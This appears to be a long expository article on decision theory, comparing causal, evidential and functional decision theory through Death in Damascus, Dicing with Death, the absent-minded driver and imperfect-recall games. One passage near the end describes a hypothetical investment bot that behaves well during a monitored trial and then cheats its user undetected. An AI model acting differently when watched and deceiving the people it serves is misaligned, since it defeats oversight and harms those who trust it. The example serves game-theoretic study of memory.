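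In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores every policy on a list and then draws an action from the best one. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so these tests show that scoring whole policies works, but not how an agent would learn the scores.

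If the environment responds discontinuously, there may be no ratifiable policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) considers agents that draw a policy at random for each episode. The environment observes the drawn policy but not the actions that policy will produce. Suppose Death is a majority predictor who goes to Aleppo in a tie. No single policy is ratifiable, but the man could use p = 0.499 on one day in three and p = 0.5 on the others. Death would then be in Damascus a third of the time, and always going to one city, or any fixed mixture of the two, would earn 2/3 on average. The man earns 0.666, so he has almost nothing to regret, even though he could have earned 0.998 by using p = 0.499 every day.

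Mandal proves that this method can fail when the agent passes through several states. An algorithm can always reach local stability, which compares actions and weights each state by how often the agent's current policies visit it. But in some problems no mixture of policies comes close to global stability, which requires that no other policy would do better, even one that visits quite different states.

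### Judging policies in advance or acts when they are taken

An agent following FDT or UDT would adopt the fair coin and obey it even when it selects Damascus. The best argument for doing so is that it leads to better results, as anyone can see beforehand. Even a CDT agent would choose the fair coin if it could bind itself before Death made a prediction, and it might pay someone to enforce that choice. An agent that judges policies in advance gets the same 3/4 without paying anyone.

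Arntzenius denies that getting richer proves an agent rational, and offers two examples. In one, Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she always backs the Red Sox, because she then expects to win 2 rather than 1 if told she will win, and to lose 1 rather than 2 if told she will lose. She loses 0.7 per game on average. If she follows CDT, she backs the Yankees and gains 0.7 per game on average. This counts against EDT, but an agent who chose a policy in advance would also back the Yankees every time.

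The two sides do disagree about Arntzenius's other example. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $10 in box A only for people who will leave the $1 in box B even after seeing what both boxes contain. Arntzenius thinks leaving the dollar would be insane, and that the problem merely rewards insanity. An agent following FDT would leave it, because people who take the dollar find box A empty.

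The best argument for CDT is that a reason to have had a policy need not be a reason to carry it out. When the coin selects Damascus, Death is already on the way to one city or the other, so the policy has already done any good it could do. By his own estimate, the man loses 1/2 on average by staying, and staying now cannot make Death any less likely to have chosen Damascus.

A defender of FDT would reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the man cannot treat the prediction as fixed while he imagines changing his mind. If his policy were to leave Damascus however the coin landed, Death would have gone to Aleppo.

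A follower of CDT may be able to endorse the fair coin after all, if he thinks he might be the copy that Death runs, as Neal imagines in Newcomb's problem. Suppose he gives this a probability of one half and cares about what happens to the real man. If he is real, choosing Aleppo gains him 2 − 3p. If he is the copy, his choice sends Death to Aleppo, which gains the real man 1 − 3p. These two rates determine the best policy, and they cancel at p = 1/2. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines the question for environments whose other parts depend on the agent's policy but are not exact copies of the agent. The calculation above does not help a man who is sure he is real, or who thinks Death predicts him without running anything that could have his thoughts.

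## Paying for a coin in Dicing with Death

CDT never requires a man to toss a coin, but it permits a free toss whenever the two cities look equally good to him. The philosopher Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) removes this option by charging for the toss.

As before, Death has already decided where to go, based on a prediction of where the man will be. A merchant now offers to toss a fair coin for a small fee. If the man accepts, he will go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether the man will accept, and which city he will choose if he refuses, but not how the coin will land. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the fee is f.

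| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | 5 − f | 5 − f |

Under EDT, choosing either city is worth 0, because the choice is a sure sign that Death will be there. Tossing the coin for a fee f is worth 5 − f, so the man should pay any fee below 5, which is half of what his life is worth to him.

The argument also works with an imperfect predictor. Gallow retells the story with two vials in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a book of essays. An evil genius has poisoned the vial she expects the drinker to choose, and she is right 60% of the time. With the same utilities, each vial is worth 4 under EDT, so the drinker should pay anything below 1 to let a coin decide.

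Under CDT, the man cannot affect where Death is. Let d be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is worth 10d and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − d). These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, while the toss is worth only 5 − f. Whatever the man believes about where Death is, one of the cities looks better than the toss. Soares and Levinstein get the same result with a life worth $1,000 and a coin that costs $1. Tossing the coin is worth $499, and one of the cities is always worth at least $500.

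### Ahmed's argument against CDT

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT and sets out Ahmed's argument in three premises:

1. CDT does not recommend buying the toss.
2. Buying the toss is the only rational thing to do.
3. A decision theory that fails to recommend the only rational thing to do here cannot be correct.

Lu accepts premise 1, which follows from the arithmetic, and disputes the other two.

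Premise 1 leaves open what CDT does recommend. On Lu's account, the man deliberates until he is evenly divided between the cities and is not inclined to buy the coin toss. His chance of survival then depends on whether Death can predict what will break the tie.

Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* distinguishes four versions of the story on this basis. The table shows what each theory seems to recommend and the average result.

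| Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor the tie-break | stay undecided: 5 | buy the toss: 5 − f |
| only the coin | stay undecided: 5 | choose a city: 0 |
| only the tie-break | stay undecided: 0 | buy the toss: 5 − f |
| both | stay undecided: 0 | choose a city: 0 |

Schwarz counts the first two versions as wins for CDT. This seems too generous, because the comparison lets only the follower of CDT randomise in his head without paying for a coin. If a follower of EDT could also choose to remain undecided, he would value that at 5 and do it.

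Ahmed needs the version in which Death can foresee only the tie-break. In that version, CDT does not recommend indecision either. Suppose the man is inclined to buy the toss with probability c, and otherwise to end up in a city that Death foresees. He survives only if he buys the toss and it goes well, so his state of mind is worth c(5 − f). This is at most 5 − f, and one of the cities is always worth at least 5. Whatever his state of mind, some city therefore looks better, so his deliberation never settles.

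| The man's state of mind | Value of that state | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided between the cities | 0 | either city: 5 |
| Certain to buy the toss | 5 − f | either city: 5 |
| Certain to go to Aleppo | 0 | Damascus: 10 |

If CDT had an added rule that ranked unstable states by their value, as Schwarz suggests, buying the toss would rank first. The man also has the least reason to leave that state, since he would gain only the fee by switching.

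CDT with this extra rule would buy the toss, and premise 1 would no longer be true of it. However, the rule also departs from standard CDT in another of Soares and Levinstein's examples. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus, and Death predicts his choice perfectly. In either city, he gets 1,000 if he escapes Death and 0 if he doesn't. On Olympus, he gets −1 if Death is elsewhere but 500 if Death is there, because he can then talk to the gods. Wherever Death is, at least one city is better than Olympus, and Soares and Levinstein point out that every standard version of CDT forbids the climb. If Death can also foresee how the man breaks ties, the ranking rule recommends climbing, since being certain to climb is worth 500 and being certain to go to either city is worth 0. A strict causal theorist would probably reject the rule because it ranks states of mind much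 as advance value ranks policies.

### Whether buying the toss is the only rational choice

Lu's simplest objection to premise 2 is that nobody should pay for something they can get for free. If the man can turn himself into a chance device by deliberating, as Harper suggested, or has a penny in his pocket, he doesn't need the merchant. This is good advice in the versions where Death cannot foresee the tie-break, but Ahmed's case assumes that Death can.

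Lu doubts that this assumption makes sense, because it is unclear how Death could tell how the man's deliberation will end when the man himself cannot. Lu considers two explanations. Death might have fitted a statistical model to the man's past behaviour, but the man has never been in this situation. Or Death might simulate the man's thinking, but the simulation would only reach the same even split between the cities.

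Neither explanation fails as clearly as Lu thinks. A tie-break can look random to the man and still depend on facts about his brain he is unaware of, and a simulation that included those facts would break the tie the same way. Soares and Levinstein's pseudo-random coin is an example. A statistical model doesn't need to be perfect either. The evil genius in Gallow's version is right only 60% of the time, and people who try to choose at random are often at least somewhat predictable.

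Lu also argues that people approve of the toss because they have a different case in mind. A footballer faces a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's face and muscles. The footballer has a gadget that sends his kick left or right at random but leaves a small scar. Under CDT, he should use it, because the goalkeeper hasn't made his prediction yet and the gadget will make that prediction unreliable. In a second version, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the footballer steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would now scar the footballer without helping him score, and that Dicing with Death resembles this second version.

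The gadget cannot change which way this goalkeeper will dive. But if he still saves 99% of ordinary penalties and cannot predict the gadget, footballers who use it will score about half the time, and those who don't will score about 1% of the time. A footballer who knew these figures might reasonably accept the scar. People who disagree about Ahmed's case will probably disagree about this one too.

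Schwarz tests the intuition by making the fee very large. Suppose the man has to give up his arms, which would cost him 4. EDT still tells him to buy the toss, which is worth 1 after the fee. But if he is sure that he will buy it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Riding straight to Aleppo would then give him the same chance of survival, and he could keep his arms. According to Schwarz, choosing a city is obviously bad, but that does not show that buying the toss is rational, because there may be no rational option.

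This makes the toss look less attractive, but the alternative works only if Death did not foresee it. If a man regularly reasons from "I will buy the toss" to "so I may as well ride to Aleppo", Death will foresee this and wait for him in Aleppo.

### Joyce on picking a city

Joyce's reply, as Gallow describes it, depends on exactly which options the agent has. In the version with the vials, deliberation ends with the left and right vials equally good and the coin slightly worse because of its cost. The agent then "picks" a vial, which for Joyce means selecting one of several equally good acts by a process that does not respond to their utilities. This process isn't rational deliberation, so a growing inclination towards the left vial does not make the agent reconsider.

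Suppose the agent must first choose between using the coin and leaving the pick until later. Under CDT, a later pick is a possible effect of the present choice, so the agent takes into account that it will lead to the poison 60% of the time. The coin leads to the poison only 50% of the time, so the agent should pay for it. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay for the coin in Ahmed's case are confusing that case with this two-stage choice.

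Gallow cannot see why it should matter whether the pick is a separate, later decision or follows deliberation immediately. In both cases the pick happens after deliberation has ended and leads to the poison 60% of the time. Under CDT, this risk counts against picking only when the pick is a separate, later decision. An agent who follows CDT would therefore pay at breakfast for a coin to settle the matter at noon, but would refuse the coin if it were first offered at noon. Gallow's objection seems right, at least if a theory should give the same advice about a risk whether it comes now or in a few hours.

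Arbital's page *Death in Damascus* shows how the same blind spot can cost money. While choosing a city, the man can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. When he is evenly divided between the cities, he thinks he has a 50% chance of survival, so he expects to gain $4.50 on average and buys the ticket. If Death can foresee how he will break the tie, the ticket never pays out.

### Rationality and success

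Lu concedes that followers of CDT will do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and they have no free way to randomise. But Lu denies that this refutes CDT, and so rejects premise 3. One could just as well invent a demon who punishes anyone who deliberates using CDT, and rationality only requires people to make the best of the options they have.

Joyce has defended CDT in a similar way in Newcomb's problem. People who take one box get rich, but they usually have a full box in front of them, and they would have been even richer if they had taken both. People who take both boxes usually have an empty one in front of them, and they get as much money as they could have.

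These replies are less convincing in Dicing with Death. Death goes where he expects to find people and does not punish them for how they deliberate. He would also catch a follower of EDT who chose a city without the coin. Everyone has one fatal city and one safe one to choose from, so those who buy the toss have no better options than the rest, yet they reach the safe city more often. A defender of CDT can still insist that no act improves the man's prospects once Death has set out, but cannot explain the difference in results by saying that the merchant's customers were lucky enough to have better options.

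FDT recommends buying the coin. If the man's decision procedure outputs a city, Death will be there. If it outputs "buy the coin", Death learns that the man will buy it but not where it will send him. With Soares and Levinstein's figures, choosing either city is therefore worth $0 and buying the coin is worth $499.

An EDT agent makes the same choice, but Soares and Levinstein think it does so for a bad reason, since it would act on any correlation. They give the example of a homeowner who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter in only two cases: the house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. If she follows EDT, she pays, because paying is a sign that she has no termites. But whether she pays has no effect on the termites,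 and people who always refuse have them no more often than people who pay. If she follows FDT, she refuses. In both examples, FDT agents follow the policy with the highest advance value.

### Being unpredictable and being uncertain

Two changes to the story illustrate Zollman's point that only Death's uncertainty helps the man, and that the man's own uncertainty is a side effect. In the first, the merchant tossed the coin last week and sealed the result in an envelope that Death cannot read. The man buys the envelope, opens it at once and obeys it. He then knows where he is going, and his chance of survival is still one half. In the second, he relies on a mental coin that Death can foresee, and he dies despite being as uncertain as possible about where he will go.

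Zollman finds the same view among game theorists. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger wrote in 1995 that each player takes a definite action rather than randomising, and that the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe what the other players expect him to do. This view fits the cases where a coin helps, but it gives an agent no reason to want to be uncertain about her own action.

If a coin toss is valuable only because of its effect on someone else, pretending to follow it may work just as well. Zollman points out that the guest whose acquaintance approves of coin-tossers would do best to toss a coin and take the large cookie however it landed, if he could get away with it. Similarly, a scientist may assign patients to treatments at random only because a suspicious colleague would otherwise dismiss the trial. Ethics aside, she would prefer to make the assignments she thought best and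 let the colleague believe they were random. Pretending does not work against Death. If the man buys the toss but intends to go to Aleppo however it lands, Death can foresee that he will be there.

Suppose the man bought the toss intending to follow the result, and the coin lands heads, which means Aleppo. If Death foresaw only the purchase, the two cities are equally good according to CDT, so the man can go to Aleppo.

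However, he has no positive reason to obey the coin, and a small difference between the cities would change his mind. If the ride to Aleppo cost a dollar, he would prefer to stay in Damascus however the coin landed. If Death could foresee that he would reason this way, Death would wait in Damascus, and the man would have wasted the fee he paid for the coin. Soares and Levinstein drop the one-dollar fare from their story when they introduce the coin.

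If the man always obeys the coin, Death can know this and still not know where he will be. But if Death can also foresee what the man will decide after looking at the coin, the toss is no longer hidden and is worth −f.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a fee for randomising

A fee for randomising can also leave a two-player game without a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has one if the players can randomise without a fee. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that rock-paper-scissors has none if randomising costs more than acting deterministically.

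In their model, each player chooses a program. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The program's complexity then reduces the player's payoff by 1 if the program is deterministic and by 2 if it randomises. Only the difference between these two deductions, f, matters.

Suppose that Ann and Bob are in equilibrium and that Ann randomises. By the Bayesian argument, with Bob's policy fixed, at least one of the three moves does as well as her mixture before the fee. She would do better by always playing that move, because she would save f, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The same argument applies to Bob, so neither of them randomises. But if both are deterministic, a player who is not winning could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. There is therefore no equilibrium, however small f is.

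Halpern and Pass have Ann reply to Bob's most likely move, which may not be good enough when f is small. If Bob plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, paper earns her only 0.01 on average, while rock earns 0.18.

The equilibrium can also disappear when randomising carries no direct penalty. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps of computation don't reduce a player's payoff and that the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A program that tosses the coin at most T times can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it cannot produce exactly 1/3. The players can get close by tossing the coin twice, assigning rock, paper and scissors to three of the four possible results, and tossing twice more after two tails. To get exactly 1/3, they would have to be prepared to repeat this without limit, which could take more than 10,000 steps and so reduce their payoff.

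A program that gives up after n pairs of tosses and plays rock is nearly as good. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of only 1/4ⁿ per round against it, which is less than a thousandth when n is 5. Halpern and Pass therefore recommend approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. With a direct fee, two players who choose each move with probability one third are in an approximate equilibrium, since each would gain only f by giving up the coin. If changing programs costs more than f, the equilibrium is exact.

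Halpern and Pass also prove that, for games in which players can compute what they need to, an equilibrium exists if the penalty for computing a randomised policy is only the average of the penalties for the deterministic policies it mixes. Another of their examples shows that such penalties can favour randomising even when nobody is trying to predict the player. The player earns 2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses 1,000 for a wrong answer and gets 1 for declining to answer. If a randomised test is fast and accurate enough to be worth running but every deterministic test takes too long, the randomised policy is strictly better than any deterministic one.

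In rock-paper-scissors with a fee, Ann still has a best policy if she judges policies in advance. If Bob is a minimising predictor, any deterministic policy earns her −1. Choosing each move one third of the time earns −f, and any other mixture earns less. She should therefore randomise if f is below 1 and act deterministically if it is above 1. With Halpern and Pass's figures, f is exactly 1 and the two are equally good. The fee makes her advance value discontinuous, because she stops paying it when her policy becomes deterministic. But the value jumps upwards there, so it is still upper semicontinuous and has a maximum.

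When Ann judges a policy in advance, she takes into account how Bob would respond if she stopped randomising, so the coin is worth up to 1 to her. In a Nash equilibrium, she has to prefer her policy when Bob's policy is held fixed, and then the coin is worth nothing to her.

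## Forgetful agents and copies with separate or shared coins

An agent can also gain from tossing a coin when nobody is trying to predict its actions, if it has to make the same choice more than once and cannot tell the occasions apart. A deterministic rule produces the same action every time, so an agent that would do better by varying its actions needs a separate toss on each occasion, independent of its other tosses.

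### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second.

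A driver with a deterministic rule never gets home, because he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. He does best by always continuing, which is worth 1. Suppose instead that he tosses a coin at every intersection and continues with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

V = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

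The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the best p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

If he tosses a single coin in the bar and follows the result all night, he will either always exit, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1. His expected payoff is therefore at most 1, whatever the bias of the coin.

| Rule | Home | Motel | Disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
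| One fair coin, tossed in the bar | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| A fair coin at each intersection | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 1.33 |

The Bayesian argument against coins does not apply here, because p affects the driver's payoff through both what he does at an intersection and how likely he is to reach the second one. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that standard decision theory assumes that states are independent of acts, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first.

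Game theorists call a player absent-minded if a single run of the game can put the player in two situations that the player cannot tell apart. Isbell proved in 1957 that a lone decision-maker can strictly gain from randomising only in this case. Without absent-mindedness, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities used in each set of indistinguishable situations, so the agent can replace them with a deterministic choice, one set at a time, without lowering the expected payoff. In any game with absent-mindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better, such as 1 for a run in which the agent takes different actions in two situations it cannot tell apart, and 0 for every other run.

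When the driver reaches an intersection, he may want to change his plan. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of his arrivals are at the first. If he now switches to continuing with probability q for the rest of the trip, he expects

(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q).

This is highest at q = 1/3, so he wants to exit twice as often as he planned. The only policy he would not want to revise this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when he plans the trip. The calculation is wrong because it counts trips through both intersections twice, once at each, although the driver gets only one payoff per trip.

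Piccione and Rubinstein's solution is for the driver to assume that his present choice affects only this intersection, and that he will follow the original policy if he comes to another. Exiting is then worth 4 × 2/5, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average at the first intersection and 1 at the second, which also comes to 1.6 when weighted by his chance of being at each. He is therefore willing to toss the coin, and his policy is ratifiable. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best policy is always ratifiable under this assumption. The driver really might be at either intersection, whereas the man in Damascus could endorse his fair coin only if he thought he might be the copy that Death runs.

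The result depends on the driver's beliefs. He could instead split the probability of each trip equally among the arrivals on that trip, which would give the first intersection a probability of 2/3. Continuing would then look better than exiting, with an expected payoff of 5/3 rather than 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein show that an agent with such beliefs can lose money. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two roads, and makes one stop on the left road or two on the right, without being able to tell the stops apart. At every stop it thinks the left road has a probability of 1/2, so it accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on the left road and loses $1 on the right. On the right road it accepts the bet twice and loses $2, so it loses 45 cents per trip on average.

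Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, pair CDT with the first way of forming beliefs and EDT with the second. An agent who follows EDT assumes that whatever he does at this intersection he also does at the other. With the second kind of beliefs he does not count any trip twice, so he again maximises 4p − 3p². Under both pairings, the policy that is best in advance is one the agent can endorse once he is driving.

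### Behaviour strategies and Kuhn's theorem

The driver who tosses a coin at each intersection is using a behaviour strategy, which requires a new, independent toss each time the agent acts. The driver who tosses only once, in the bar, is using a mixture of whole plans, because that toss picks a deterministic plan for the entire trip.

For most agents the difference does not affect results. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who always remembers which situations they have faced and what they did in them. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that for every mixture of plans, some behaviour strategy gives each outcome of the game the same probability as the mixture does. Suppose that a player chooses left or right twice and wants to play left-left half the time and right-right half the time.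 A player who remembers the first move can choose it with a fair coin and then repeat it, so they don't need to toss a coin before the game.

A player who forgets the first move cannot use separate tosses to match the second move to it. The same textbook gives a one-player example with four outcomes, in which no behaviour strategy assigns probability one half each to left-left and right-right, because independent tosses that sometimes produce each of these will also sometimes produce a mismatch. The driver has the opposite problem, since no mixture of plans ever takes him home.

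In standard games, perfect recall is both necessary and sufficient for mixed and behavioural strategies to be equivalent. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) finds that when players may be unaware of some possible moves, perfect recall is necessary only if their awareness stays constant during play.

### Which coins a program can toss

The blog post *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) proposes treating an updateless agent, which judges whole policies, as the only player in a game with imperfect recall. It takes the best behaviour strategy as the solution. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant objected in the comments that this assumes the agent can toss a coin separately each time it decides. If it can only choose among whole plans, it never has a reason to randomise and cannot solve the driver's problem.

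Garrabrant thought it was an empirical question which of these models is accurate, and offered a test. Someone copies you and puts the two identical copies in identical situations. Each copy must choose A or B, and you win only if they choose differently. If each copy can toss its own coin, you win half the time, and if they can't, you always lose.

cousin_it replied that it seems reasonable to let the driver flip a coin whenever he faces a choice. Garrabrant largely accepted this. He had been thinking that a deterministic agent must produce the same output in the same situation, but the two intersections only have to be indistinguishable to the driver, not identical. Even so, he pointed out that a deterministic program loses the two-box game unless it has an outside source of randomness. He suggested studying two kinds of updateless agent, a deterministic one and a randomised one. The second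 is just the first with a fair coin that it can flip as often as it likes for free. He did not know which kind he was himself.

A deterministic machine can carry out any single plan that a mixture might select, and if nobody is trying to outguess it, it loses nothing by always following the best one. To carry out a behaviour strategy, it needs an input that varies from one occasion to the next. The driver could use his watch instead of a coin, continuing whenever the second hand is in the first forty seconds of the minute, as long as the time between intersections varies enough to make the two readings independent.

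The driver could do even better if the readings were dependent. If the drive between the intersections always took exactly one minute, he could continue in even-numbered minutes and exit in odd-numbered ones. He would get home whenever he reached the first intersection in an even minute, so he would earn 2 on average instead of 4/3. But the watch would then carry information from one intersection to the next, and Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such external memory aids. A coin tossed in the bar does not help in the same way, even combined with tosses on the road, because whatever its result, the driver still has only a behaviour strategy to follow.

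Tewolde and colleagues give a more practical example. A company installs the same recommendation system on many people's phones, and the phones do not contact the company for a day. A deterministic system would show every user the same content, so the company would learn very little about what people like. It can test different content on different users if each phone makes its own random choice. The copies are like a single forgetful agent, since none of them knows what the others have done.

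### Randomising as a substitute for memory

Icard regards limited memory as the more interesting of only two good reasons to randomise, because it applies even to an agent that is ideal in every other way. One of his examples is a driver who will come to 35 stop signs at empty intersections. Each time he drives through without stopping, he has a 10% chance of a fine of 20. Stopping wears out the car at an increasing rate, so K stops cost 1.1^K in total.

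| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 70.0 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |

The last rule is best, but the driver has to keep count to follow it. If he remembers nothing, his only deterministic options are the first two. By skipping at random, he makes about 70% of the saving he would have made with a good memory.

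In a second example, an agent must learn whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, where both are equally likely at the start. It guesses after every toss and has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule is to start by guessing 99% and switch permanently to 90% at the first tails. The guess is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once.

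The agent does better if it can sometimes switch back. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found the best rule in the early 1970s. The agent always moves to the 90% guess after tails, and after each heads it returns to the 99% guess with a probability of about 0.03. In the long run it is right about 77% of the time, whichever coin it is watching. Switching back at random lets the agent respond to the frequency of tails, although it cannot count them.

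Icard explains that Kuhn's theorem fails for machines of a fixed size. After 500 tosses, every deterministic machine with two states performs close to chance, so no mixture of such machines can match the randomised one. The theorem fails in the same way when a restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different people ate there in a year but cannot keep a full list. With too little memory, no deterministic method can give a close estimate for every possible sequence of customers, but a randomised one can.

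None of these coin tosses has to be secret. A patrol officer whose position does not depend on the driver's behaviour could watch him toss the coin without making it less useful to him. The case for randomising therefore does not depend on any view about predictors, but it disappears if memory is easy to provide. With a reliable notebook, the absent-minded driver would earn 4, three times his expected payoff from the best coin.

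More memory cannot lower the value of a lone agent's best policy, since the agent can ignore what it remembers, but it can do harm when others are involved. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes an investment bot that Alice first uses in a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, she catches it and the game ends, but if it cheats afterwards, it takes her money undetected. A bot that cannot remember whether the trial is over has a reason to behave well both times, so Alice trusts it. A bot that can remember will behave well in the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both of them worse off.

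### A predictor's simulation as a copy

A predictor that simulates an agent creates the same kind of problem as the highway if the agent cannot tell the simulation from reality. The agent faces the same choice twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, and what it should do depends on whether the two choices use the same coin.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* analyses a variant of the adversarial offer. The boxes still cost $1 each, but the predictor now simulates the agent and puts $3 only in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither.

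Suppose first that the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, and that each takes either box with probability one half. The agent's box contains the money half the time, so it gains 3/2 − 1, or 50 cents on average. In general, if it takes the boxes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its expected gain in dollars is

(p₁ + p₂)/2 − (3/2)(p₁ − p₂)².

This is highest when both probabilities are one half. In the original offer, the buyer could gain by sometimes refusing, but here the predictor never fills both boxes.

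If the agent and the simulation share a coin, they always take the same box, so any box the agent pays for is empty. The agent loses $1 every time it takes a box, so its best policy is to take neither.

| Policy | Average gain, separate coins | Average gain, shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Take neither box | $0 | $0 |
| Always take box 1 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Fair coin between the boxes | $0.50 | −$1.00 |
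| Take neither half the time, otherwise a random box | $0.25 | −$0.50 |

In intermediate cases, the simulation copies the agent's random bits with probability r and otherwise draws its own. The fair coin is then worth 0.50 − 1.50r dollars, so the agent gains from using it only if r is below one third.

With separate coins, a follower of CDT who thinks he may be the simulation can endorse the fair coin and no other policy. With a shared coin, he cannot endorse the best policy. Suppose he intends to take neither box and thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated. If he is real, each box holds $3 with probability one half, so taking one would gain 50 cents on average. If he is the simulation, taking a box only affects where the money goes, which makes no difference because the real agent won't take a box. Taking a box therefore looks 25 cents better than taking neither. But if he always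 reasons like this, the simulation does too, and he pays $1 for an empty box. The paper concludes that its method of reconciling CDT with the best policy needs independent randomisation.

In another of the paper's examples, a predictor punishes randomising by running four simulations of the agent with separate coins and leaving both boxes empty unless all four do the same thing. If they all take the same box, it puts $3 in the other, and if they all take neither, it puts $3 in a box at random. The agent's best policy is to take a box only about 4.6% of the time. All four simulations then usually take neither box, and the agent gains about one cent on average. A predictor that relies on samples detects randomising only when the samples disagree, so an agent that nearly always does the same thing can avoid most of the penalty.

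### When a player needs one coin for two decisions

Some forgetful agents, unlike the driver, need a shared coin toss rather than separate ones. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a forgetful penalty shoot-out, a variation on a game Philipp Wichardt published in 2008. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. If the two choices differ, she misses. If they match, she scores unless the goalkeeper has jumped the same way. Suppose a goal is worth 1 to her and anything else 0, and the keeper wants to keep her payoff low.

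This game has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. If the keeper favours one side, the shooter should always shoot to the other, and the keeper should then switch. If the keeper tosses a fair coin, the shooter scores half the time by always choosing left or always choosing right, and less often by any other policy. But if she always picks the same side, the keeper will no longer want to toss a coin.

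Nash's existence proof requires that a player with two best replies can randomise between them without loss. The shooter cannot do this with separate tosses. If she tosses a fair coin for each choice, her two choices match only half the time, and she scores with probability 1/4.

The minimax theorem fails for the same reason. If the shooter has to use separate tosses and the keeper knows her probabilities, she cannot guarantee more than a 1/4 chance of scoring. If the keeper has to commit first, his best option is to toss a fair coin, and she then scores half the time. A forgetful player may therefore lose a lot when an opponent learns her probabilities, even if her draws stay hidden, whereas an ordinary player of a zero-sum game loses nothing.

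A single coin tossed before the game would solve the problem. The shooter could play left-left on heads and right-right on tails, and would score half the time against any keeper who did not see the toss. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this but exclude it, because remembering the result would be a form of memory. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) treats behaviour strategies as the natural choice for forgetful players for the same reason, and *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) traces the view back to Kuhn. The view is convincing for one person with a bad memory. Game theorists also model a team whose members act separately for a common goal as a single forgetful player, and there the view is less convincing, because the members can agree on the result of a toss before they part.

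### How hard it is to find a good policy

A lone forgetful agent in a finite game always has a best behaviour strategy, because its advance value is a polynomial in its probabilities, like 4p − 3p², and is therefore continuous. An algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time if the agent has perfect recall. For forgetful agents, Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility, even if the agent faces only one kind of situation and acts only a few times. Any polynomial in such probabilities is the advance value of some forgetful agent's policy, so the general problem is as hard as maximising polynomials.

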